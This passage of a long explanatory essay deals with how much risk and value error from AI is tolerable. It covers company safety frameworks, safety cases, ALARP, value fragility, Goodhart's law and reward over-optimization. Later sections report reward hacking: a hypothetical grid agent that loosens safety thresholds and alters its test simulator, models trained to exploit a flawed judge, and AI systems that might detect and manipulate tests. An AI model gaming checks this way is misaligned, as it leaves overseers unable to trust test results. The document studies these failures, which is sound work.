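At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which they would regard severe risks as intolerable without adequate safeguards. Companies publish these thresholds in documents called frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision for each criterion from across the frameworks would have scored 54%.

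Low marks are unsurprising, because the criteria describe an ideal taken from industries with decades of experience. The marks also cover only what companies promise in the documents, and companies may do more or less than they promise. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. The grading scale is open-textured too, since one assessor could rate as "partially addressed" (25%) what another would rate as "moderately addressed" (50%).

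The frameworks did especially badly at stating how much risk the company would accept. Meta scored highest on this, with 22%, and no company combined the severity of a harm with its probability. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or did hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI gave a figure for deaths and damage from misuse but set no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but did not define "heightened risk" or "severe harm".

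Companies revise these texts often, and Anthropic has since replaced the one that earned it 34%. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy set out the safeguards needed at each level of capability to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not provide them. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), current as of 2 December, Anthropic no longer promises to keep its own risk acceptable whatever its competitors do. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months that analyzes the risk remaining after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it.

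When Anthropic introduced these reports, it said they would "quantify risk", but the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, are in words. For example, the report describes expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and severe misalignment that pervades a model's behavior unnoticed as "very unlikely". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) says the company raised one rating from "very low" to "low" after security incidents involving its models. A reader can't tell from the words alone whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

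An estimate of residual risk also assumes that the safeguards are on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors, and that the company downgraded a verdict it had reached in February.

The EU AI Act is no more exact. Article 9(5) requires providers of high-risk systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants, to reduce risk until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who judges this or by what measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) quotes it alongside a separate provision for the most powerful general-purpose models, which calls for measures proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks. Developers can show compliance with the Act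 by signing a code of practice that requires them to submit a safety framework, so the law relies partly on the companies' own wording. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a framework with vague commitments is hard to violate.

#### Safety cases

A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, whereas in a safety case the developer argues that one model is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, arguments that the model meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope, such as public access through a website. Reviewers presume the model is unsafe until the arguments persuade them otherwise. The developer can argue that a weak model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, but has to argue that safeguards would contain a stronger one or that it would not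 attempt serious harm.

Buhl and colleagues give an example of an exact objective: the chance of the system causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people must stay below 1 in 10 million a year. HSE's benchmark of 50 deaths once in 5,000 years, extended in proportion, allows an accident killing 1,000 people once in 100,000 years, so the AI example is 100 times stricter. But stating an objective exactly does not make it possible to check whether a system meets it. A developer relying on experience alone would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event, added up across all its systems, to show with 95% confidence that the rate was this low.

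| Text | Harm | Probability it allows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, as scored | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not stated |
| xAI's framework, as scored | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind's framework, as scored | "Severe harm" | Not stated |
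| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Catastrophes, such as existential threats | Whatever the company finds the benefits justify |
| AI Act, Article 9(5) | Each hazard, and all of them together | An "acceptable" level |
| Example from Buhl and colleagues | An event killing 1,000 or more people | Less than 1 in 10 million a year |

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the method. An aircraft is safe because its designers reduced hazards at every stage, and test flights are only part of the evidence. They argue that frontier AI safety cases mostly come at the end of development and rest on the developer's failure to find anything wrong.

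Even the full method has critics. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that there is little robust evidence of how well safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that a safety case can turn into mere paperwork. A review highlighted this danger after the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in 2006.

### The case for a number

Koessler and colleagues distinguish risk thresholds from two substitutes that are easier to measure. One is the computing power used to train a model, which is a poor guide to danger. The other is whether the model has dangerous capabilities, which is a better guide but doesn't show how likely anyone is to suffer harm. A risk threshold directly states how much risk is acceptable, as American aviation rules do when they allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours.

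A numerical risk limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to spend heavily on a model and then decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. It also lets engineers replace one safeguard with a better one and helps them direct money to the largest risks. But estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a company that must stay below a limit has a reason to produce low ones. Someone also has to decide how much danger to the public a model's benefits justify, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to make that decision.

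They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add no more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a deadly biological attack. Analysts estimate that five groups a year attempt one, that the model's unrestricted help would raise each group's chance of success by two percentage points, and that one group in ten gets past the safeguards. The added risk is

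5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.01,

or 1 in 100, which is ten times the limit. The company could comply by improving its safeguards until only one group in a hundred gets past them. It could also work backward and find that the existing safeguards are good enough only for models whose help adds no more than 0.2 percentage points. That figure becomes the capability threshold, and testers can look for it by comparing how well people do with and without the model.

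If each of the three estimates is wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of a thousand. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A result above the threshold would count against releasing the model, alongside other evidence, but would not automatically block its release.

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer draw a harsher conclusion from the same uncertainty. They reviewed five frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025 and found that none stated an acceptable level of residual risk or a plan for estimating it. The essay is part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series whose authors speak only for themselves.

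Collman and colleagues object that when a company lists the dangers it can foresee and guards against each one, it implies that all the others are negligible. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments at the time because it did not yet understand the capability well enough. They reply that poor understanding is not evidence of low risk. Tests can also miss capabilities, so a reassuring result gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, but companies tend to treat it as an upper bound. Collman and colleagues want developers to publish estimates of the total risk and the chance that tests or safeguards fail, along with the level of risk the developers are willing to accept, even if the numbers are guesses.

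Koessler and colleagues' worry about artificially low estimates applies to this proposal too, but a published numerical guess is much easier to challenge than "very unlikely". Anthropic's current policy meets part of the demand, since it requires an overall risk assessment and commits the company to admitting when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms.

### Putting a frontier developer through the ALARP test

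A British inspector would begin by comparing the developer's precautions with recognised good practice. Feakins and colleagues note that frontier AI lacks the established regulations and industry standards that supply safety requirements elsewhere. The best provisions in the 12 frameworks could be a starting point for identifying good practice. Amazon's framework, for instance, describes its security measures over nearly three pages. But HSE examines a practice before accepting it, and Stelling and colleagues checked only whether the frameworks mentioned each practice.

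Some companies also judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. The versions of their safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored let OpenAI and Anthropic consider whether a rival's model already posed the same danger. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Hand refused to excuse tug owners for lacking radios just because few others carried them. Unlike the tug owners, Anthropic argues that pausing while rivals continue might increase the total danger. But under ALARP, British regulators leave such effects to government policy.

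The next step requires estimating probabilities. These estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten even for chemical plants, where engineers know a good deal about how pumps and valves fail. There is no comparable failure data for a new frontier model, and none for human extinction. Anthropic also warns in its policy that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

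British law puts the burden of proof on employers, partly because they know most about the available precautions. The same reason applies to AI developers, and safety cases put the burden on them too. Under Anthropic's policy, though, the company usually judges its own argument. The chief executive and another company officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the board and a separate trust must also approve if the case depends heavily on the risk that other developers would pose anyway. The policy requires outside review only for highly capable models whose published reports omit important information, or when the trust asks for it.

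#### When the loss has no limit

The final step compares cost with benefit. Let *r* be the amount by which a safety measure reduces the probability of human extinction, *L* the size of that loss, and *F* the disproportion factor. The developer must adopt the measure unless it costs more than

*F* × *r* × *L*.

If *L* is infinite, this limit is infinite for every *r* above zero. The developer must then take every measure that reduces the probability, whatever its price, and the formula cannot rank a cut of one percentage point above a cut of one in a trillion. Those measures include abandoning the model, which would reduce the risk at a finite cost. HSE subtracts any new risk that a measure creates, but if a delay might let a reckless competitor take the lead, the calculation becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

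Feakins and colleagues recognize that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems to make the severity infinite. They argue that ALARP eases this problem, because whoever is responsible for the risk may deploy the system once the burden of further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

This argument fails as arithmetic, because any reduction in the risk of an infinite loss is itself worth an infinite amount. It is more convincing as a description of what inspectors do, since they seldom calculate expected losses. A developer that had adopted every measure with an identifiable benefit could stop there, however bad extinction would be. But another month of testing would nearly always have some benefit, and unless the loss is given a finite value, the developer has no grounds under the ALARP test for refusing it.

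One way to get a finite value is to multiply HSE's figure of £2,264,000 per death by the roughly 8 billion people now alive, which gives about £18,000 trillion.

| Cut in the probability of extinction | Most the developer must spend, at a factor of 10 | Same, if the loss is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | £18 trillion | No limit |
| 1 in a million | £181 billion | No limit |
| 1 in a billion | £181 million | No limit |
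| 1 in a trillion | £181,000 | No limit |

The test now separates large reductions from tiny ones, but the amounts depend on a moral choice about whom to count. They leave out everyone not yet born, and including future generations could make them many times larger. HSE's figure also reflects what people would pay to avoid small risks to themselves, and applying it to human extinction is arbitrary. Even if everyone accepted the figure, a thousandfold error in *r* would raise the required spending from £181 million to £181 billion.

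The upper limit on tolerable risk is just as hard to extend. An extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would be within HSE's limit on individual risk to members of the public, but would mean 800,000 expected deaths a year. If the allowed frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, HSE's benchmark for industrial accidents would allow extinction only once in 800 billion years. The two limits differ by a factor of 80 million, and HSE designed neither for this purpose.

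Collman and colleagues say that developers of superintelligence must prevent every error of this kind "globally and indefinitely", which amounts to a tolerance of zero and avoids having to choose a figure. But they also propose halting any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits, and that comparison is informative only if the loss is finite. Their objection to ALARP holds even for a finite loss, because the calculation has no answer if the size of the loss is unknown. The builders of a bridge know that its collapse cannot kill a billion people, but frontier developers don't know how bad the worst outcome could be.

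### A bounded task: checking welds

ALARP works much better for a model with a narrow task. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to sort X-ray images of welds into four groups: sound, cracked, porous, and lacking penetration (the metal has not fused all the way through). On 246 test images, the network misclassified two of 64 cracked welds and seven of 45 porous ones as sound. It correctly classified all 60 welds that lacked penetration.

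The researchers then put the cost of a human inspector at £350 per image, the cost of a repair at £500 to £3,000, and the average loss from an unrepaired weld that lacks penetration at about £97,500. They put the loss at half that for a crack and a tenth of it for porosity. They compared a human inspector, the network alone, and a hybrid in which the inspector checks only the welds that the network flags as cracked or lacking penetration.

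| True state of the weld | Inspector | Network alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porous | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lacking penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

*Expected cost per image, including repairs and failures.*

The inspector is cheapest for every kind of defect, because missed defects are so expensive, and the hybrid is cheapest for sound welds. If the three kinds of defect are equally common, the hybrid is best overall when more than about 84.5% of the welds are sound. The researchers assume that the inspector never makes a mistake, which biases the comparison in the inspector's favor.

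The same method shows when to stop testing the network, since more tests are useful only if they might change which option the company chooses. For 100 images of welds that lack penetration, the researchers calculate that even perfect knowledge of the network's error rates would be worth no more than £5,107, so under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis the company can refuse tests that cost more. If HSE's bias toward safety is applied at a factor of 3, the company would have to spend up to about £15,300.

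Di Francesco and colleagues think the method applies wherever computer models inform high-consequence decisions. That seems too broad, because the weld calculation needs a complete list of outcomes, measured error rates and a limit on the loss. A frontier model may meet these conditions in one job but not in another. Habli and colleagues criticize most work on frontier safety cases for assessing models apart from any setting. They want each case to cover the whole system in which a model operates. A pipeline company that used a frontier model only to read weld images could run the same calculation as for the small network. The model's developer could not rely on that result when deciding whether to release the model to the public, because other users might ask it for help with a weapon.

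## How much error an AI's value target can tolerate

A neural network that read weld X-rays passed two of 64 cracked welds as sound. A company could still decide whether to use it, because the researchers had put a price on each mistake. No comparable figures exist for mistakes about human values, so a developer who calls a value target "close enough" has to explain what would count as too far off. LaCroix (2026) similarly argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that "aligned" means little until someone specifies for whom, to what degree and by what standard.

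### Range, limit and rate

Courts and regulators tolerate imperfect decisions in at least three ways, one of which is to accept a range of answers. When an appeal court leaves a custody decision alone because reasonable judges could differ, it treats several arrangements as good enough. The child could live with either parent, or with each in turn, and none of these would be a mistake. If several value targets for an AI are acceptable in the same way, developers only need to find one of them.

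A limit rules out an answer regardless of its other merits. A judge should not send a child to live with a violent parent, even if that parent lives beside an excellent school. HSE's upper limits on the risk of death work in much the same way, since the cost of safety does not normally excuse exceeding them.

Courts also tolerate some wrong decisions. In a civil case, the plaintiff normally wins if the claim is more likely true than not. Suppose a court hears 100 cases in which the evidence makes the claim 60% likely. It will find for all 100 plaintiffs and be wrong in about 40 cases, which is better than finding for all the defendants and being wrong in about 60.

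A decision-maker can have a low error rate and still cross a limit. An AI system that placed 999 children in homes any judge would accept and one with a parent known to be violent would have an error rate of 0.1%, probably lower than any court's, but that one placement would cross a limit.

Some proposals for AI set firm limits and allow a range of choices within them. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, want developers to train AI systems to be competent within the bounds of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within these bounds, they would leave a wide range of legitimate trade-offs that different people could settle differently. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) describes a procedure that fits this structure. The system first discards every action that breaks a hard constraint, such as one on privacy or deception, then picks the best of the rest according to softer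 preferences, such as style. If every action breaks a hard constraint, the system can decline to act.

The constraints are open-textured too. Kazeev and Phan would let a model write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial, and many real pitches fall between the two. They also concede that developers cannot enforce honesty as strictly as they might like, because users would stop using an assistant that scolded them for wanting a sales pitch.

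A tolerated error rate is much harder to carry over to an optimizer. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains collide. The agent assigns the same values to the first three settings but rates the collision at 1.0. It is right about three quarters of the settings but will choose the collision every time, because an optimizer picks the option with the highest score even when that score is wrong. With 20 switches there would be more than a million settings, and a single error of this kind could still determine which one the agent chooses.

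A bound on the largest error would limit how much people could lose. Suppose the agent's score for every setting is within 0.05 of its true value. The agent can overrate the setting it chooses by at most 0.05 and underrate the best setting by at most 0.05, so its choice is at most 0.10 worse than the best. But developers who test only a sample of settings cannot establish such a bound without some reason to think the untested ones are similar. Cross and colleagues prove, for a continuous model of the world, that a target can stay within any chosen margin of human values in almost all states and still lead a powerful optimizer to the worst one. They stress that they have shown only that such targets exist in theory, not how likely training is to produce one.

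### Wrong weights and missing goods

The effect of an error also depends on what kind of error it is. Suppose an AI system divides 100 units of resources between two goods, such as food and medicine. If food gets *a* units and medicine gets *b*, the true value of the result is

√*a* + √*b*.

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. The best split is 50/50, which gives √50 + √50, or about 14.14.

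Now suppose the system's target gives food twice the weight it should have, so that the system maximizes 2√*a* + √*b*. This score is highest when another unit would add the same amount to it whether it went to food or medicine. That happens when food gets four times as much as medicine, so the system chooses 80/20. The true value of that split is √80 + √20, or 13.42, which is only 5% below the best possible despite the twofold error in the weight.

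| Error in the target | Food / medicine | True value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 / 50 | 14.14 | None |
| Food has twice the correct weight | 80 / 20 | 13.42 | 5% |
| Food has ten times the correct weight | 99 / 1 | 10.95 | 23% |
| Medicine is missing | 100 / 0 | 10 | 29% |
| Both goods count, but without diminishing returns, and food counts for 1% more | 100 / 0 | 10 | 29% |

Leaving medicine out of the target does more harm than overweighting food tenfold. The last row has the smallest error in the weights, but that error does as much harm as leaving medicine out. The system maximizes 1.01*a* + *b*, so one more unit of food always adds slightly more to its score than one more unit of medicine, however little medicine is left. Someone checking the target would find both goods listed with nearly correct weights.

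With more goods, the damage from omissions can be much larger or much smaller. If there are 25 goods, the best allocation gives each of them 4 units, for a total value of 25 × √4, or 50. A system that counts only one good gives it all 100 units and gets √100, or 10, which is 20% of the best total. If the target omits just one of the 25, the loss is only 2%, because that good's units go to the others. Wrong weights do limited harm in this example. As long as the target gives no good more than twice the weight of another, the loss cannot exceed about 6%, whatever the number of goods.

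This calculation assumes that people can do without any one of the goods. Suppose instead that they need at least 1 unit of each to survive. A target that omits one of the 25 goods is 96% complete, but the system allocates nothing to the missing good and everyone dies. The target with weights up to twice as large as they should be remains safe, since even the least favored good would get just over 1 unit. Developers would therefore gain more from learning which goods are essential than from refining the weights of goods already on the list.

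### The theorem about missing attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about omissions. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy, a simplified target that mentions only some of them. They show that the robot eventually leaves the person worse off than any level one cares to name, under these assumptions:

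- The person never changes the proxy, and at least one attribute is missing from it.
- The person always prefers more of each attribute, and the proxy score always rises with more of each attribute it mentions.
- Resources are limited, so the robot cannot keep increasing one attribute without eventually reducing another.
- The robot continues until the proxy score is as high as it can go, or keeps raising it without end.
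- For any level of value, the possible states of the world that reach it form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- A missing attribute can fall low enough to do the necessary damage.

The allocation example does not meet the last condition. Medicine cannot fall below zero, and having none of it only removes its contribution to the total, so the loss stops at 29%. But suppose the second good is clean air, which a factory can push below zero by polluting. Suppose also that each unit below zero subtracts one unit of value. A system that counts only the factory's output could raise that output to 400 units by taking clean air down to −300. The true value would be √400 − 300, or −280, and more pollution would still raise the output the system counts.

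The harm from an incomplete proxy may not show at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. As the system optimizes this proxy, true value rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens with any other pair of the four attributes.

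One remedy is to make the robot leave attributes its target doesn't mention as they are. Suppose the world starts with 60 units of food, 20 of medicine and 20 unspent. A robot whose target counts only food, but which may not change the amount of medicine, will spend the remaining 20 units on food. True value rises from 12.22 to 13.42 even though the target still omits medicine. This remedy is difficult because the robot has to avoid disturbing things that nobody has listed. The person can also keep replacing the target as circumstances change, which helps if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react.

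According to Cross and colleagues, Neth (2026) found the theorem insightful but objected that the model considers too few kinds of proxy, since a target might include every attribute and still be simpler than human values. Cross and colleagues therefore studied targets that include everything people care about but get the trade-offs wrong. Such a target guarantees some efficiency, because the optimizer ends up where no attribute can increase without another decreasing. But some target of this type leads to any given point of that kind, however little people like it. For example, an AI system that runs a restaurant, and whose target includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, may buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many bad meals as possible. The same failure occurs in the last row of the table, where the system gave up medicine entirely although medicine was in its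 target.

### Is human value fragile?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued that omissions in an AI's values could destroy nearly everything worth having. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagines a mind with almost all human values except boredom, our dislike of repetition. It might replay one excellent experience forever. A second mind values the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not whether the discovery or the friend is real. A third pursues real discoveries but doesn't value conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one value whose omission alone would be fatal, not that this is true of every value. The Alignment Forum's *Complexity of value* compares nearly correct values to a ten-digit phone number with one wrong digit, which does not connect you to someone 90% like your friend.

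Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, replies in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that an AI trained on human examples is unlikely to make this kind of mistake. She compares the problem to drawing a face. A child drawing from memory may leave out the nose, but image generators trained on many photographs almost never do. Similarly, a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, but a trained system is more likely to get everything slightly wrong, for instance by valuing satisfaction a little too much relative to joy. Grace does not see why that would be a disaster.

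Grace also argues that human values form a region rather than a point. People would probably still differ after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. An AI whose values fell inside this region would be no worse, on average, than a stranger with power over the future. An appeal court allows a custody judge a similar range of acceptable decisions. Grace concludes that the disagreement is about how close an AI's values have to be to human values, and that nobody knows the answer.

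Yudkowsky and Grace are mostly discussing different rows of the table. Yudkowsky is concerned with value targets that omit some goods, including essential ones, while Grace is concerned with targets that get the weights slightly wrong. Both can be right about their own case, so how much these errors matter depends largely on which kind training produces. The faces are good evidence that learned systems seldom leave out features obvious in nearly every example. They are weaker evidence about values that rarely show in behavior, because people seldom face choices that would reveal, for example, how much they care whether their friends are real.

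The comparison with faces also relies on typical outputs. Grace mentions having once seen a generated face made of neon green goo, and expects that developers could make such failures very rare. Making them rare would be enough for a system that produces faces at random, but not for one that searches for the highest-scoring face. In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this kind of search part of the definition of fragility, which is the claim that slightly different values tend to lead in importantly different directions "when subject to extreme optimization". Grace doubts that AI systems will optimize so single-mindedly, and also accepts that the argument from small errors fails if a system only pretends to have learned the values it was taught. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answer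 the essay point by point. They hold that existing work or a slight change to the original argument deals with Grace's objections, and that current alignment techniques are probably not good enough.

#### An attempt to put a number on it

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate a minimum for how much information about people's preferences a fixed target must contain to be safe in the hands of a very capable system. The target must contain at least

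*K* / *p*

bits. Here *p* is the best average chance that a capable system has of bringing about any one particular outcome. *K* measures the gap between the value the target has to secure and the value that a system would secure by pursuing an arbitrary target. Dividing by *p* makes the requirement grow when outcomes are hard to attain, because the target then has to identify many safe alternatives in case the first ones turn out to be impossible.

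If safety requires a value of 0.5 and an arbitrary target would give about 0.01, *K* is about 2.3 bits. With *p* at one in a million, the target needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files. With *p* at one in a trillion, it needs about 290 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an AI agent maintaining an energy grid's software might need a far larger target, because describing one safe outcome might take terabytes and the target might have to cover millions or billions of them.

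The main theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This rules out the generalization from examples that Grace's argument depends on. In an extension, Marklund and colleagues let similar outcomes share the same value and argue that the requirement could stay very large, because similar outcomes are often possible or impossible together. They leave other forms of generalization to future work. The theorem therefore describes a situation in which an AI's value target can't feasibly be made accurate enough, but it doesn't show that human values fit that situation.

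### Acceptable misalignment

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, start from the assumption that some error will always remain and ask when society should accept it. They are concerned with robots that keep learning after they leave the factory, so their designers cannot foresee everything the robots will do. They compare such a robot to a playground, where children will sometimes fall however good the design is. The builders can still keep the climbing frames low, put soft ground beneath them and advise parents to stay close.

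In their account, the risk that remains after all these precautions is acceptable if it meets three conditions:

1. **Limited.** There are credible bounds on the harm. Besides probability and severity, assessors consider how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, whether the damage is reversible, and whether small risks could add up.
2. **Justified.** Someone can publicly defend the decision to tolerate the risk, including who bears it and who had the power to accept it. A product can sell well and still fail this test if the people at risk had no information or no alternative.
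3. **Modifiable.** People can revise the assessment. Hotter summers have led to children burning themselves on playground equipment, for example, which an earlier inspection might not have considered.

The first condition treats the severity of an error separately from its frequency. A frequent failure may be tolerable if its effects are contained and easy to repair, but a catastrophic or irreversible harm is not acceptable just because it is unlikely. In the allocation example, an 80/20 split that somebody can correct next month would probably pass, but a split that left people without an essential good would not.

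To apply the conditions, van Lier and colleagues propose introducing robots in stages. Developers first test a robot's abilities and make sure its appearance doesn't mislead people about them, for instance by removing eyes that cannot see. A group of experts then decides where it may be used. Next it works in an organization such as a museum or hospital, where staff can stop behavior they find harmful or useless. It may enter private homes only after these stages, and it may learn only within the boundaries set during them.

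The proposal by van Lier and colleagues gives no numbers for how probable a harm may be, how many people it may affect, or how much a developer must spend to reduce it. Developers must reduce the remaining risk "as far as reasonably possible", which resembles ALARP but has no risk bands, disproportion factor or established body of good practice. Two expert groups could read the same file on a hospital robot that drops a tray once a week and disagree about whether its failures are limited. The proposal improves on the EU AI Act's undefined "acceptable" level mainly by listing what people judging the risk should consider.

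The conditions are also easier to meet for the robots van Lier and colleagues discuss than for some other AI systems. A robot in one home can injure only a limited number of people, and a monitoring team can switch it off and remove it. They leave language-model systems, which may serve millions of people at once, to later work.

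## What happens when an optimizer searches the space a standard leaves open

Courts and regulators mostly apply their standards to conduct that people chose for ordinary reasons. A driver picks a speed to get home on time, and few drivers search for a maneuver that a judge would wrongly approve. An optimizer, like the agent with the railway switches, takes whichever action scores highest, and that may well be one the judge would wrongly approve. The judge's record on ordinary conduct then gives little idea of how often the judge will be wrong about the optimizer's actions.

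### How search picks out a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge, human or machine, checks plans against a standard such as reasonable care and wrongly approves 1% of them. On one ordinary plan, the judge makes this mistake 1% of the time. If an optimizer generates 100 independent plans, the chance that the judge would wrongly approve at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

With 1,000 plans, it is more than 99.9%.

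The optimizer will choose that plan only if it finds the plan, can carry it out, and the plan outscores every sound one. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the score, the winning plan is misjudged only 1% of the time, however many plans the optimizer compares.

There is usually some connection, because the law mostly forbids things that somebody would gain from doing. Skipping a precaution saves money, so a plan that skips one without the judge noticing tends to score higher than a careful plan. The last column of the table assumes that a typical misjudged plan outscores about 98% of the sound ones.

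| Plans compared | At least one is misjudged | Optimizer picks a misjudged plan, if mistakes are unrelated to score | Same, if misjudged plans tend to score higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 27% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 1% | 65% |

*The judge approves all the sound plans. In the last column, scores follow bell curves two standard deviations apart.*

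A more accurate judge postpones the problem. A judge who wrongly approves one plan in 10,000 reaches an even chance of at least one mistake after about 6,900 plans, instead of the 69 it takes at an error rate of one in 100. It also helps if the plans are not independent, since a judge may make no mistakes on 1,000 small variations of a sound plan.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately added flaws to a judge to see whether a model trained on its scores would learn to exploit them. They trained a small language model on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions, while a larger model scored its answers. They added a bonus to the score for one irrelevant feature at a time: certain words, a blessing, a particular format, or praise for the answer itself. In six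 of the eight combinations of task and feature, the model learned to get the bonus while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. In the other two it never did, perhaps because the feature was so rare in those tasks that the model hardly ever produced it.

The model was quicker to exploit features that already tended to accompany good answers. On the instruction tasks, it was exploiting the favored words by step 116 of training but took until step 478 to exploit self-praise. Such exploitation could lower performance substantially. A model given a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on a health test, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

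### The kinds of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

The mildest form is *regressional*. If an inspector's safety ratings contain random error, the top-rated of 100 designs is probably good but also probably overrated. If the errors and the designs' true quality follow bell curves of equal width, only half of the winner's apparent advantage is real, on average. Searching more designs still helps, but less than the ratings suggest.

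In the *extremal* kind, a measure that works in the usual range fails outside it. For example, the target that counted food and medicine without diminishing returns goes badly wrong only when the split between them is uneven.

The *causal* kind occurs when someone changes the measure without changing what it was supposed to track. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and has to reduce outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages but creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

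Finally, in the *adversarial* kind, someone with different goals exploits the measure. In the usual example, which may not be true, British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. The kinds often occur together. For example, the grid agent also has to pass simulated safety tests, and it does so by altering the simulator.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that these effects tend to appear in sequence as optimization gets stronger, with the regressional kind first and the adversarial kind last. If so, developers who test a weak system may find only random error and wrongly conclude that more search will do no harm.

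El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. They prove that the version that applies depends on how common very large errors are. Someone judging plans should therefore worry less about the average error than about the occasional very large one.

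### Measurements of over-optimization

Developers often train language models against a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a system optimizes too hard against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to match its choices between answers. In the simplest test, a language model wrote *n* answers and the researchers kept the one a small reward model scored highest. As *n* grew, the large model's score for the chosen answer rose at first and then fell.

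The results fitted a simple formula. Let *d* measure how far the selection has moved the system from its original behavior, with *d*² equal to ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The true gain is then

*d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*),

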